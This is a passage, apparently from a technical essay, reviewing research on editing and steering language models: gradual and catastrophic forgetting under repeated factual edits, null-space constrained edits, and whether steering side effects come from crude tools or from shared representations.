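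Akshat Gupta and colleagues found this kind of decline in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). As they made more factual edits with ROME and MEMIT, the models gradually lost earlier edits and general ability, then suddenly collapsed. Good test results after ten edits may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will perform after a thousand.

One remedy is to allow only changes that leave protected keys alone. If the columns of a matrix $K$ are the protected keys, the weight change has to satisfy

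$$\Delta W K=0.$$

The last row of the table follows this rule for the key (1, 1). Both edits now hold, but the value for (1, −1) moves even further from where it started. Two weights can't store three independent values, so protecting everything would make further edits impossible. Real layers have thousands of inputs, which leaves much more room for edits. Junfeng Fang and colleagues use this principle in *AlphaEdit* (2025), which estimates the protected directions from general text. They reported that models kept most of their general ability after thousands of factual edits, by which point models edited with earlier methods had broken down.

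These results are about facts, but thousands of preferences over one list of options may involve the same few keys. For a large repair, computing all the changes together, or fine-tuning on comparisons drawn from the intended ranking, may be safer than making one edit after another.

### Poor tools or shared representations?

If the side effects of editing come mainly from crude tools, better tools should eventually remove them. But if a preference and an ability depend on the same activations or weights, changing one will affect the other however careful the engineer is. Siu and colleagues call the side effects they measured "entanglement" but make no claim about what causes them.

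Much of the damage comes from the editing tools. Rotating an activation instead of adding a vector, or steering only some of the tokens, preserves more ability for a similar change in behaviour. Prompting provides even better evidence, because a prompt made Gemma-2-2B express concepts far more strongly than the simplest steering vector did, with less than half the loss of relevance. The same weights can therefore produce the behaviour with less damage than that vector causes, so shared representations can't explain all of the damage.

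The side effects depend partly on which vector is added, since random vectors had almost no effect on the behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. They attribute this to entangled concepts. The vectors evidently contain something that affects the other behaviours, but that could be a flaw in how researchers build them. If the examples of thorough answers are also more confident, a vector averaged from them will contain both properties, even if the network represents them separately.

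The pattern from elaborate to terse answers fits that explanation. It accounted for about 64% of the variance in the steered models, but when Ong and colleagues scored the same 67 behaviours in unsteered text, the largest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10%. The behaviours vary much more independently in normal use. However, earlier work they cite found that steering vectors still interfered with each other when they were made perpendicular. Some of the interference must therefore arise in later layers, which can process two separate inputs with the same weights.

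The similar curves for steering and fine-tuning in Xu and colleagues' experiments could mean that every method meets the same limit in the network, or only that all three methods push activations too far when their strength is multiplied. Ji built a small ethical model in which one number set the importance of a promise. It shows that a clean edit is possible when a network keeps a priority separate. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, steering along one direction changed both favourable judgements and judgements of what is true.

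Some side effects would remain even with perfect tools and separate representations, because they follow from the new preference. A model that prefers short answers will leave things out, and one made more cautious about money should give different investment advice. Engineers have to decide which of these consequences to accept before counting the rest as damage.

A direct test would be to change one preference, such as how much a model favours early rewards, by the same amount with several methods, including fine-tuning that penalises changes in all other behaviours. If the remaining damage kept shrinking as the methods improved, the methods would be the cause. If very different methods all stopped improving at the same loss in the same abilities, shared representations would be the better explanation.
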